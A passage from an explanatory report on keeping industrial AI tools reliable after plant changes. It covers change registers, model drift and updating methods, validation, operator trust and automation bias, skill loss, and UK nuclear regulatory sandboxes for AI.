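The exchanger still needs 60% of the full flow, so its temperature controller now opens the valve to 87%. The outlet temperature stays on target. The model treats the 87% opening as 87% flow, so it overestimates steam use by 45%. Staff may start to look for a steam leak that doesn't exist.

With the register, the planner enters the valve's tag in the work order, and the database finds the model and holds the job until the model's owner replies. The owner asks for the new valve's data sheet and sees how it differs from the old one. Before the work starts, the owner suspends the estimate, tells its users and switches to the fallback. After the work, the owner adds the formula above to convert each opening into a flow, so the model and its old records remain usable. Real valves depart from the catalogue curve because the pressure across them changes with the flow, so a technician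 measures the condensate at about five openings to correct the curve. The model then runs in shadow for about a week. Finally, the owner records the exact time of the swap, because anyone who later trains a model on a mixture of openings from the two valves will get a bad one.

The work this creates can become unmanageable. If 100 of a site's 1,000 monthly work orders affect a model and each review takes half a day, the reviews need more than two full-time engineers. Mundy warns that people try to bypass a change process that is too slow. A planner can screen out most jobs by checking whether the new part has the same part number, settings and position as the old one. If it does, comparing the model's residuals before and after the work is probably enough.

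The register depends on accurate and complete entries. Software can copy the list of data channels directly from the model's configuration, which is safer than having someone type it. Equipment and procedures are harder to list, since a model may depend on a cleaning schedule that appears nowhere in its code.

### Changes without a work order

Flixborough also shows how much can change without anyone filing a request, through actions that staff wouldn't have thought of as modifying the plant. Turney reports that in late 1973, during a miners' overtime ban, the plant switched off its reactor stirrers to save power. Output didn't suffer, so the stirrers stayed off, and some later investigators believed this contributed to the disaster. Before the reactor cracked, staff had sprayed cooling water on a small leak, and nitrate in the water attacked the steel. Mundy adds that some technicians had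 adopted their own start-up method.

Even people who are looking for changes miss some. IChemE describes a plant whose start-up team tried to work out the consequences of each modification as they made it. A year later, a repeat review of the pressure-relief system found twelve places where the original assumptions no longer held.

Scheduled reviews catch some changes that work orders miss. OSHA requires a site to revalidate its hazard analysis at least every five years, so that it matches the current process, and to certify every year that its operating procedures are current. A site could review its models on the same dates, and ask operators to show how they actually do the job. But these intervals are far too long for ageing, which put the heat exchanger's estimate off by 15 °C within 300 days. Monitoring has to catch gradual changes, so an alarm on a CUSUM chart should open a change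 request, just as a new valve does.

Staff changes should also trigger a review of the tool. At Flixborough, an electrical engineer without the necessary qualifications took over coordination of the maintenance department after the mechanical engineer left. If a model's owner leaves and nobody takes over, a work order that requires the owner's reply will stay on hold indefinitely, or somebody will override it.

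### Ways to respond

Once staff know that the fault is in the model and not in an instrument, they can correct the model, limit its use or remove it. The times in this table assume one laboratory result a day.

| Response | Data needed | Time | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction | One result, or preferably several | A day to two weeks | It is right only near the conditions of the latest samples |
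| Recalibration of a few settings | About 10 to 20 results under varied conditions | Two weeks or more | The shape of the relation has changed, not just its scale |
| Moving-window or recursive updating | A steady supply of results | Continuous, with a lag of weeks | The model forgets conditions it hasn't seen lately, or learns decay as normal |
| Transfer learning | Tens to thousands of results, depending on the model | Minutes to compute, but weeks or more to collect data | New training overwrites old knowledge that is still valid |
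| Full retraining | Results from every operating mode, often hundreds | Months | There are too few new records, or the old ones are no longer true |
| Restriction to advice | None | Minutes | Operators follow the advice anyway, or lack time to judge it |
| Withdrawal | None | Minutes, if the fallback is ready | Staff are out of practice, or another model still reads the output |

*Bias correction* is the bias updating that refineries already use. If engineers correct the full gap after each laboratory result, they also carry that result's random error into the next estimate. With independent random errors and no drift, this makes the typical residual 41% larger than with no correction. Correcting only a fifth of the gap each time reduces that increase to about 5%, but it then takes ten results to remove 90% of a genuine shift. Mundy recommends a due date for every temporary change so that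 a short-term arrangement doesn't become normal, and bias corrections should have one too.

*Recalibration* adjusts a few numbers that describe the change and leaves the rest of the model alone. For example, the fouled exchanger's heat-transfer capacity $UA$ has fallen from 10 to 7 kW/K. Subtracting the model's error of 15.4 °C works at the original flow, but when the flow halves, the true outlet temperature is 120.4 °C and the corrected estimate is 118.3 °C. If the engineers instead put the new $UA$ into the model, its estimates are right at both flows, provided that $UA$ doesn't vary with flow. The Grampian breast-screening service needed a different kind of recalibration, a new threshold for each version of its machines' software.

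*Moving-window updating* refits the model to the last $W$ results and ignores everything earlier. *Recursive updating* adjusts the coefficients after every result and lets old ones fade. After result $n$, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda^{\,n-i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is a laboratory result, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's estimate for it, and $\lambda$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the model's memory is roughly 20 results, which is 20 days with daily samples but 80 days at the Slovnaft depropanizer's actual rate.

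Fading memory causes trouble when the plant runs steadily. After 60 results at one feed rate, earlier results from other feed rates have less than 5% of their original weight. Many combinations of coefficients fit a single operating point equally well, so the coefficients can then drift, and the estimate may be badly wrong when the feed rate changes. A sensible precaution is to update only when the inputs have varied enough to show how the process responds.

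*Transfer learning* continues training the existing model on a small set of new data. *Full retraining* trains a new model from scratch. The depropanizer's 181 usable laboratory results took more than two years to collect, so full retraining after a major change there would require either a very long wait or extra sampling. Old records can shorten the wait after an input shift but not after concept drift, and the problem is worse if the tool's own warnings have altered the log.

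Restriction and withdrawal need no new data, so one of them should usually come before repair when a wrong estimate could hurt somebody. For the depropanizer, restriction would mean disconnecting the estimate from the controller but leaving it on the operator's screen. Withdrawal is better if the plant can't collect enough results to keep the model valid, or if it has bought an analyser that measures the quantity directly. The register also matters here, because a leak-detection model that depends on a withdrawn estimate might keep reading its last value indefinitely.

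### A model update at a coal-fired power station

*From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of transfer-learning methods on plant data. The data come from a 660 MW power station, where a preheater uses hot flue gas to warm the incoming air and soot collects on its plates. A neural network estimated the pressure drop of the gas across the preheater from six temperatures and two oxygen readings.

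The team trained one network on two five-day batches of data from January and another on two eight-day batches, then ran both on later data. They counted a model as failed when its average daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row. Both models failed between 7 and 10 April. The team updated each model with the batch in which it failed and the batch before, and tested it on the rest of April. They compared retraining only the network's last layer, retraining all layers, and using an ensemble, which combines several networks.

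| Root-mean-square error | Five-day batches | Eight-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, on its January test data | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
| Updated, last layer only | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| Updated, all layers | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Updated, ensemble | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

According to the paper's abstract, the ensemble was the most accurate option for five-day batches, but in the paper's own figures, retraining the last layer did better. With eight-day batches, retraining all layers returned the error to its January level. This makes sense because a small data set can support a few new parameters better than many. These results come from one preheater and one failure, so other plants shouldn't treat five and eight days as a rule.

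Collecting data for the update took much longer than the computing. Choosing the settings of the original networks took 14 to 19 minutes and the final training less than half a minute, but the update needed 10 or 16 days of data. The station had a great advantage over a plant with a soft sensor, because an instrument measured the pressure drop every eight minutes, which gives 1,800 examples in 10 days. A plant with one laboratory result a day would need almost five years to collect as many.

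The cause of the failures is less clear. Temperatures and the relations between variables had changed since January, and the team had also switched from ten-minute to eight-minute averages, which they consider part of the cause. The change of season seems a more likely cause, because the temperature of the incoming primary air had changed more than any other variable, and both networks had been trained only on January data. A model trained on a full year of data might not have failed in April.

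The study also leaves out some comparisons that an engineer would want. Ashraf and colleagues didn't try a bias correction or train a new network from scratch on the same April data. They also didn't rerun the updated networks on January's data, which would have helped show whether the networks would still work the next January. They do warn of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network trained on new data gets worse at handling the old data.

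### How fast do models decay?

Engineers might hope to retrain models at a standard interval. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns of decay in four common kinds of model on 32 datasets. In each run, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it unchanged after a random delay, and divided its error by the error at the time of training. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% got worse over time.

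This doesn't mean that 91% of AI tools in use will fail. Vela and colleagues give no threshold for what counts as getting worse, so a slight rise in error may count the same as a very large one. Fifteen of the datasets cover flight delays at American airports, eleven cover share prices, four cover waiting times at hospital clinics and two cover weather in Basel. None is from a factory or power station. The 128 combinations aren't independent, because four models share each dataset and the same storm can delay flights at several airports. The 91% figure also comes from models that nobody maintained.

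It could even be too optimistic for a plant, because the team deliberately chose datasets with no abrupt changes in the outcome. The datasets therefore include nothing like a new valve or a switch of feed.

A static model always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, change. This makes Vela and colleagues' further claim, that this "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from drift, hard to accept as stated. The experiment does show that a drift too small to notice can be enough to make a model less accurate, and that models differ greatly in how they respond to it. On one dataset, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for about a year and then abruptly got much worse.

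So an engineer can't use the 91% figure to decide when to retrain. It is more useful to repeat the experiment on the plant's own records, by training on one year and testing on each later month to see how soon the error becomes unacceptable. The same test helps to choose between models before deployment. It can also reveal a yearly cycle in the errors, which Vela and colleagues found for flights and clinics even though the data didn't look seasonal. On the weather data, a network trained on three months had a stronger cycle and higher error peaks than one trained on twelve.

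### Before a changed model returns to service

By Turney's account, staff tested the Flixborough bypass by filling it with nitrogen at 9 bar, and it held, though according to HSE's summary there was no pressure test at all. The British Standard required a test at 14.3 bar, which would very probably have burst the bellows. A test slightly above normal pressure showed only that the pipe would survive normal operation, which it did for almost two months. Similarly, a changed model needs a harder test than a comparison on the data that prompted the change.

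It needs new results that took no part in the update, covering the conditions the plant will meet. The number of results limits what the test can show. If the average residual of $n$ independent results is zero, the true bias could still be as large as about

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations in either direction. Sixteen results reduce that to about half a standard deviation. With daily samples that takes 16 days, and at the depropanizer's usual rate about nine weeks, so a plant may want to pay for extra samples while a model is under test.

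Unconverted old records are a fair test of an updated model only if the plant still behaves as it did when they were made. If the plant still makes last year's product grade one week in four, the model must give good estimates for that grade, and last year's records can test whether it does. But if the plant has permanently replaced its steam valve, a model that fits the unconverted records well is wrong. The team then has to recreate the old feed rates and temperatures with the new valve in place and take new measurements.

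The next step is shadow running, which should last long enough to cover the operating modes the tool must handle. A week is enough for a column that goes through its whole operating range every day, but too short for a model that must handle a grade the plant makes once a quarter. When Google's mammography system ran in shadow at London screening sites, about two weeks were enough to show that its threshold was wrong.

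Shadow running works well for estimates but less well for controllers. While a new controller runs in shadow, the old one is moving the valves, so the plant never responds to the new one's outputs. Those outputs could be sensible for a month, and the controller could still make the column oscillate when it takes over. After shadow running, the new controller should first act within narrow limits, with an operator watching.

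*Version control* means keeping every version of the model and everything that produced it, so that staff can tell which version gave an estimate and can restore an earlier one. In a plant, the equipment may have changed since the earlier version was in use. If staff restored version 3 of the steam model after the valve was replaced, its estimates would be wrong immediately, because that version was made for the old valve. Staff therefore need to record the equipment each version was tested with, and to check a restored version the same way they check an update.

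The plant also needs a fallback that staff have practised. For the depropanizer, operators could run on the temperature at the bottom of the column and more frequent laboratory samples, with a wider safety margin on purity. If the thermometer there caused the tool to fail, the fallback will fail too. Staff can find such problems cheaply by practising. If the tool saves €2,000 a day, running without it for one eight-hour shift a month costs about €8,000 a year.

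### Three approaches to approving changes

The strictest advice is Adelard's for nuclear sites, which calls for configuration control over the training data, test data, algorithm, training process and finished model. When engineers update conventional safety software, they work out which parts the change affects and retest those. Adelard thinks this rarely works for a trained model, since even the order of the training data can alter the result significantly. Any change to what goes into training is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. If the operating environment changes, the AI also needs an update unless the operator can show that the old training and test data suit the new environment.

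Adelard also expects the operator to decide in advance how it will identify changes that could affect the AI, which is the purpose of the register. It warns that maintaining the safety justification may be feasible only where the operator expects very few changes. A factory that rebuilds its lines every couple of years would struggle to meet that condition, so it should probably keep AI out of safety functions altogether or put an independent protection system behind the AI.

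Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) grade the effort required by consequence. A company first states what the whole system must achieve. It then gives the machine-learning part a level from 0 to 1 for avoiding risk and from 0 to 2 for performance. These levels determine how strict the requirements are for that part's data, model and operation, including how staff will maintain its accuracy. The company records its answers in a template, which it can show to its own managers and outsiders as evidence.

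One of the guidelines' worked examples is a tool for detecting early signs of trouble, between 20 minutes and a few days ahead. At the levels the guidelines provisionally assign to it, the training data need not include abnormal conditions but must cover normal operation thoroughly. By that standard, a change in normal operation leaves the data incomplete, and the company would have to sample again. Grading tools by level makes sense for plants with dozens of them, but it depends on getting the level right. A plant change can affect the required level as well as the model, for example when the company removes a manual check downstream.

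The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical AI in advance. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers generally need a new submission for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and it assesses their impact. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the final guidance of December 2024 added a section on version control that the draft lacked.

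A factory could borrow this idea for routine maintenance of a soft sensor. Its plan might allow engineers to refit the four coefficients of the depropanizer formula on the latest 60 laboratory results. The new version would have to beat the current one on 16 further results and run in shadow mode for two weeks. Any other change, such as adding an input or using the formula on another column, would need a full review. The plan should also limit how far the model can move from the version the site originally approved, because ten small updates can each pass the test and together hide fouling in the column.

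The FDA's plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes to its own device. The maker of the AI tool in Grampian wouldn't have learned from such a plan that the mammography machines were about to get a software upgrade. A plan could have included a ready-made threshold for each software version, but the hospital would still have had to notice the upgrade and report it.

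## How can operators learn to trust the tool only as far as it deserves?

Reviews and monitors help a plant decide when to suspend a tool. While the tool is running, operators have to decide how much weight to give each output, often before any laboratory result arrives. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it leads to. Only behaviour affects the plant, so in practice calibrated trust means matching reliance to the tool's reliability as it changes.

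An operator's reliance on a tool has to vary with the conditions under which the tool is good or bad, which Lee and See call *specificity*. Relying on it the right amount on average isn't enough. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. An operator who accepts 900 of them at random matches the tool's reliability exactly, but on average accepts only 810 of the right ones and rejects only 10 of the wrong ones. That makes 820 correct decisions, compared with 900 if the operator had accepted everything. At the depropanizer, an operator with well-calibrated trust would rely heavily on the purity estimate while the usual feed is running. After a switch to a heavier feed, the same operator would give the estimate little weight until several laboratory results had confirmed it.

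### Why a long good record makes a change harder to notice

Suppose an operator has compared a soft sensor's estimates with 1,000 laboratory results, and 990 were close enough. Then the plant changes, and only 70% of the estimates are close enough. After 100 more comparisons, the sensor's lifetime record has fallen only from 99% to 96%, so an operator who relies on that record will hardly notice the difference.

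A good record also affects how people interpret a disagreement between the model and the laboratory. Suppose the model normally has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of making a serious error. If a laboratory result contradicts the model's estimate, the laboratory is ten times more likely to be wrong, and an operator who blames it is reasoning correctly. If a second, independent sample disagrees in the same way, the model is more likely to be wrong, because the chance of two separate laboratory errors is only 1 in 10,000. If the feed has just changed and the model now has a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong, a single disagreement is enough to make the model the more likely source of the error, by about 25 to 1, but an operator who hasn't heard about the new feed will still blame the laboratory.

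People also check a reliable tool less often. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States warn in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that people may stop monitoring an AI system because it usually works well, and then they are no longer an effective backup. If a plant cuts its laboratory samples from daily to weekly after a good year, a CUSUM chart will take seven times as long to detect the same error.

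The same paper points out that reactor operators have good reason to trust their ordinary gauges, because these are predictable and an operator can usually spot a faulty one by comparing it with another instrument. Operators often can't check an AI estimate this way, because the plant bought the tool to estimate something it couldn't easily measure.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people use an AI on cases unlike its training data. Participants recruited online worked on three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and guessing someone's profession from a short biography. For the first two, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants older than about 25, then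 tested it on younger ones as well. Each participant saw the AI's predictions while judging ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. The AI's accuracy was about 10% lower on the younger defendants and about 7% lower on biographies shorter than those in its training data.

On familiar cases, people with AI assistance tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On the younger defendants, they agreed with the AI less often, including when it was wrong, and occasionally did slightly better than it. This is only mildly encouraging, because the gap narrowed at least partly because the AI got worse. Its score fell from between 65% and 68% to near the 60% that people scored unaided on familiar cases. In the biography task, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

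The experiment also covers the easier half of the problem, which resembles input shift. A defendant's age was on the screen, so an attentive participant could notice that the case was unusual. Concept drift is harder to notice because the operator's readings look the same as last month's.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as providing the clearest estimate of this bias available. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

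*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features. The table groups the results of both experiments by the readers' level of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Scans with a false AI mark rated unremarkable, AI hidden | The same scans, AI shown |
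|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. The aneurysm study includes a comparison without AI, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 ratings.

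Experience helped in both experiments. When the advice was wrong, experience protected the most experienced aneurysm readers completely, but the most experienced mammogram readers were still wrong more than half the time. Unlike these doctors, an experienced plant operator gained much of that experience before the plant changed, so it may be out of date in the same way as the model.

### From the clinic to the control room

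These percentages do not estimate how often operators would follow a bad soft sensor. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly even to medical practice, because the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice far too regularly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, treats applying the same findings to ultrasound as an extrapolation, and running a distillation column differs from reading mammograms much more than ultrasound does.

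Control-room operators have some advantages over people who read mammograms. A changed plant usually makes a model wrong in the same direction day after day, so evidence of the error accumulates, whereas each mammogram is a separate problem. Operators can also ask for another sample, look at the steam meter or talk to the next shift.

Other differences make the operator's job harder. A radiologist can form an independent opinion from the mammogram, but nobody can see the impurity in a liquid hydrocarbon stream. The readers in Dratsch's experiment saw only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began, whereas a soft sensor may have been right for two years. The experiment didn't vary the number of correct suggestions, though, so it doesn't show how much a longer good record would matter. An AI that controls equipment also alters what the operator sees. Wheatley (2025), a safety consultant,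 argues in the conference abstract *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management* that supervisors will find it harder to tell which changes come from the process and which from the AI. He offers no data, but the controller at the fouled exchanger hid the fouling in a similar way.

So the experiments are good evidence that trained people follow plausible wrong advice, and weak evidence about how often operators would.

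### Which measures improve decisions?

The measures that suppliers and regulators usually propose for building trust are meant to help operators judge how far to rely on a tool, but some may only make operators rely on it more.

**Explanations.** Liu and colleagues gave some participants interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age or criminal record and watch how the prediction changed. In both defendant tasks, these participants were more likely to find the AI's assistance useful, but their decisions were no better. They were also more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues also review earlier research, which found that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI.

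An explanation of a soft sensor's estimate describes the formula, not the column. After a change of feed, it could accurately show how much the pressure, temperature and heat supply each contributed to the estimate. All three contributions would look sensible, but the explanation would leave out the composition of the feed because the formula doesn't use it. Explanations may still help an engineer repair a model, but they are a poor way to protect an operator.

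**Displaying uncertainty** has somewhat better support. Liu and colleagues cite two studies in which a confidence level helped people judge when to agree with an AI. But concept drift leaves the confidence level as high as before, so operators who have learned to rely on it will be more misled than those who never had it. A plant could instead show the last few laboratory results beside the estimate, with the date of each. The results respond to concept drift, and the dates show when nobody has checked the tool for a month.

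Operators need to be told the tool's limits before they can respect them, but general warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning such as "This tool can make mistakes" doesn't help operators pick out the mistakes. Staff could instead identify the risky period by displaying "Do not use for 48 hours after a change of feed" on the screen when the feed changes. The experiment doesn't show whether such specific instructions work better, but operators can at least follow them.

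Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people's trust in a tool is affected by both the accuracy they are told about and the accuracy they observe. A "98% accurate" label based on a test from before the plant changed would therefore still encourage trust that the tool no longer deserves.

**Training on failures.** The three nuclear regulators suggest that training cover how to identify AI failures, take control and hand it back. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends training people to judge when an AI may be unreliable, along with clear explanations and visible uncertainty. It cites no trials of these measures, so its recommendations rest on professional judgement.

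A plant can test its training on a simulator. An instructor shows operators a purity estimate that has drifted and records how long they take to question it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, and a plant can score its exercises the same way. Some operators would have made the same mistake unaided, so the plant also needs a round without the tool for comparison. The exercises should include cases where the tool is right and another instrument is wrong. Otherwise staff may learn to reject the tool even when it is right.

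**Shadow running** produces direct evidence about the tool, as it did about the mammography threshold in London. It can also help operators learn how much to trust the tool if they write down their own judgement before seeing its output and compare the two when the laboratory result arrives.

However, a short run without problems proves less than people tend to think. If $n$ independent comparisons contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as

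$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 19% after 14 comparisons and 3% after 100. These limits apply only to the plant as it was during the run.

**Increasing a tool's authority gradually** limits the harm it can cause while staff are still learning what it can do. ONR recommends strict controls at first, some of which the site can relax as it gains experience. This is sensible, but ONR offers no evidence that it makes operators' trust more accurate. Each stage without an incident also adds to the good record that makes a later change hard to notice. A plant should therefore decide in advance which changes, such as a new feed or a replaced instrument, will automatically send the tool back a stage.

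Of these six measures, shadow running has the clearest evidence of improving a decision, though engineers made that decision, which was about a threshold. Some evidence suggests that displaying uncertainty helps people's judgement. There is evidence against interactive explanations, at least for the people and tasks that Liu and colleagues studied.

### Keeping the skills that the fallback needs

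An operator who correctly decides not to trust the tool still has to run the plant without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of that ability in experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on colonoscopy video. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, some from before its introduction and some from after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

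The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on, which suggests one possible mechanism. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may search less actively when there are none.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

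| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

None of the differences between the first and last periods was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that nothing was lost. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after removal runs from about 23% to 31%, which doesn't rule out a drop of five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, one of them only 14. The trial also lasted long enough for doctors to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss.

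Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some patients while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore disappear once people have to work without the AI again.

If so, the Polish result is the more relevant one for a plant. When a tool fails, operators who had been relying on it until then have to take over at once, without months to recover their skills. They could also lose more skill than the doctors did, because a doctor using AI still handles the instrument and examines the whole colon, while an operator whose column runs under AI control may not practise the task at all.

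The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but kept no statistically significant gain after its removal. A plant that judges trainees only by their results with a tool could wrongly conclude that they have learned to work without it. The plant should therefore hold some assessments on the fallback, just as experienced staff should regularly practise on it. ONR considers skills especially important where people make the final decision, or where they have to intervene for safety when the AI is unavailable.

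### The UK's nuclear sandbox, 2023

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone deploys it. ONR and the Environment Agency ran one on AI over eight months, and describe it as the first in the nuclear industry worldwide. Their report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, describes expert discussion rather than an experiment. Adelard drafted mock safety cases, and participants from operators, regulators and universities examined them in workshops. The findings are not formal regulatory positions.

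One application was a tool to support claims of structural integrity, which are claims that inspections will find defects in a component before it fails. Human inspectors already found around 90% of defects. The tool could act as an *adviser*, which recommends things to inspect, or as a *supervisor*, where nobody inspects anything the tool classifies as sound. The supervisor role could spare inspectors unnecessary radiation doses.

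Whether the tool serves as an adviser or a supervisor matters a great deal if it later becomes less accurate. Suppose it also finds 90% of defects, and its misses are independent of the inspectors'. When the tool is an adviser, inspectors still examine everything, and the site acts on whatever either of them finds. A supervisor tool instead selects what the inspectors examine.

| Share of defects the tool detects | Defects found with the tool as adviser | Defects found with the tool as supervisor |
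|---|---|---|
| 90%, as tested | 99% | 81% |
| 50%, after an unnoticed change | 95% | 45% |
| None | 90% | 0% |

The adviser column applies only if inspectors' trust in the tool matches its reliability. If they start to look less carefully wherever the tool has found nothing, it gradually becomes a supervisor, although nobody has approved the change.

The workshop participants said the tool's output could become invalid if organisational culture or attitudes to defects shifted, if the system or the components around it aged, or if hardware changed, for example to a digital device that rounds its numbers differently. Shifts in attitude are easy to miss because no work order records that inspectors have become more tolerant of, for example, damage to graphite. The participants advised that when a site transfers a model to a new phase of operation, it should assume the old training data are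 inadequate unless someone demonstrates otherwise.

They recommended deploying the tool in phases, first as an adviser and later as a supervisor, starting on systems with no safety, security or environmental significance. The pace should depend on how much authority the tool has, how serious a failure would be and whether the model continues to learn. They also graded the tool's use by the component's safety significance. Machine learning could inform automated processes on components of low significance. On more significant ones, it could help to optimise safety margins if the site treated the uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant components, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case, though it might still provide insight.

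Where the consequences could be significant, the advice was to assume the AI fails with a probability of 1 until better methods exist for assessing its uncertainty. In the table above, that means judging each role by its last row. The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they feared such figures would encourage the wrong behaviour.

In the second application, a robotic arm would handle highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox, where a wrong movement might break the seal. To justify autonomous operation, the participants proposed replacing the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault, so that nobody would have to prove that the AI never makes a violent movement. They also wanted the algorithm locked, and thought that continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable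 in any safety role.

The advice on people is less convincing. Participants in the workshop on structural integrity wanted to start with "a spirit of distrust", but blanket distrust is no better calibrated than blanket trust, and the chest X-ray experiment suggests that a general warning may not make people distrustful. They also expected that operators may eventually have to justify overruling the AI. If a site asks for reasons only when operators disagree with the tool, agreeing becomes the easier choice, so the site should sometimes ask for reasons when they agree too.

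### What the 2026 project added

ONR led a second sandbox, which finished in March 2026, and its report came out in April. It covered more detailed proposals from four companies, all for static models that each perform a single task on images.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want an AI to examine X-ray images of welds. It would separate images of welds with defects from those of cleared welds, and a second AI would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only periodically check the cleared ones. The companies aim to show with 95% confidence that the system detects 90% of actionable defects, which is the current industry standard.

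This gives the AI much of the supervisor's role, so the periodic checks matter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have an actionable defect and the AI finds 90 of those 100. If the radiographer reviews 100 cleared images at random, the chance that any of them shows a missed defect is only about 10%. If a new welding machine then reduces the AI's detection rate to 50%, the chance rises to about 40%, so the review would probably find nothing, and staff might take that as further evidence that the tool works.

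Mixing images of known defects into the AI's work would test it much faster. Out of 30 known defects, a tool that detects 90% would find about 27, and one that detects 50% would find about 15. Demonstrating a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence takes at least 29 defects, even if the AI finds every one. The images would have to come from the current welding and X-ray equipment, but defective welds are scarce because manufacturing quality is high. Retesting after a change could be slow unless the site deliberately makes some bad welds.

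The other proposals concern nuclear waste. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services are considering an AI that would estimate from video how runny a sludge is and advise how far to fill a storage container. Qualified staff would make the final decision. Another AI would pick out particular waste items for sorting.

ONR found no fundamental reason these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether they meet the requirements will depend on the detailed design. It expects the general lessons from one use to speed up the next, although a site would still have to revalidate the system for each new use. It says not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends a framework for assessing which changes matter. Adelard's advice is less flexible and usually calls for complete revalidation.

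### Does this much caution cost safety?

Refusing to use an AI is not always the safer choice, because people who sort waste by hand or inspect radioactive components may receive radiation doses that a machine could spare them. The Canadian, British and American regulators say, for example, that the risk of an AI damaging a glovebox's containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of lower doses to operators. In a 2024 policy paper, ONR reported that nobody had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function in the civil nuclear sector. It also warned that preconceived ideas about what a regulator will accept can lead to overly conservative thinking.

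The second sandbox took account of this objection. ONR asks companies to compare an AI's risks and benefits with those of the alternatives over the whole life of the system, and the sandbox explored more ambitious uses than the companies had proposed. ONR (2026) announced the results in May, saying that companies could safely pursue a wider range of uses within the existing rules.

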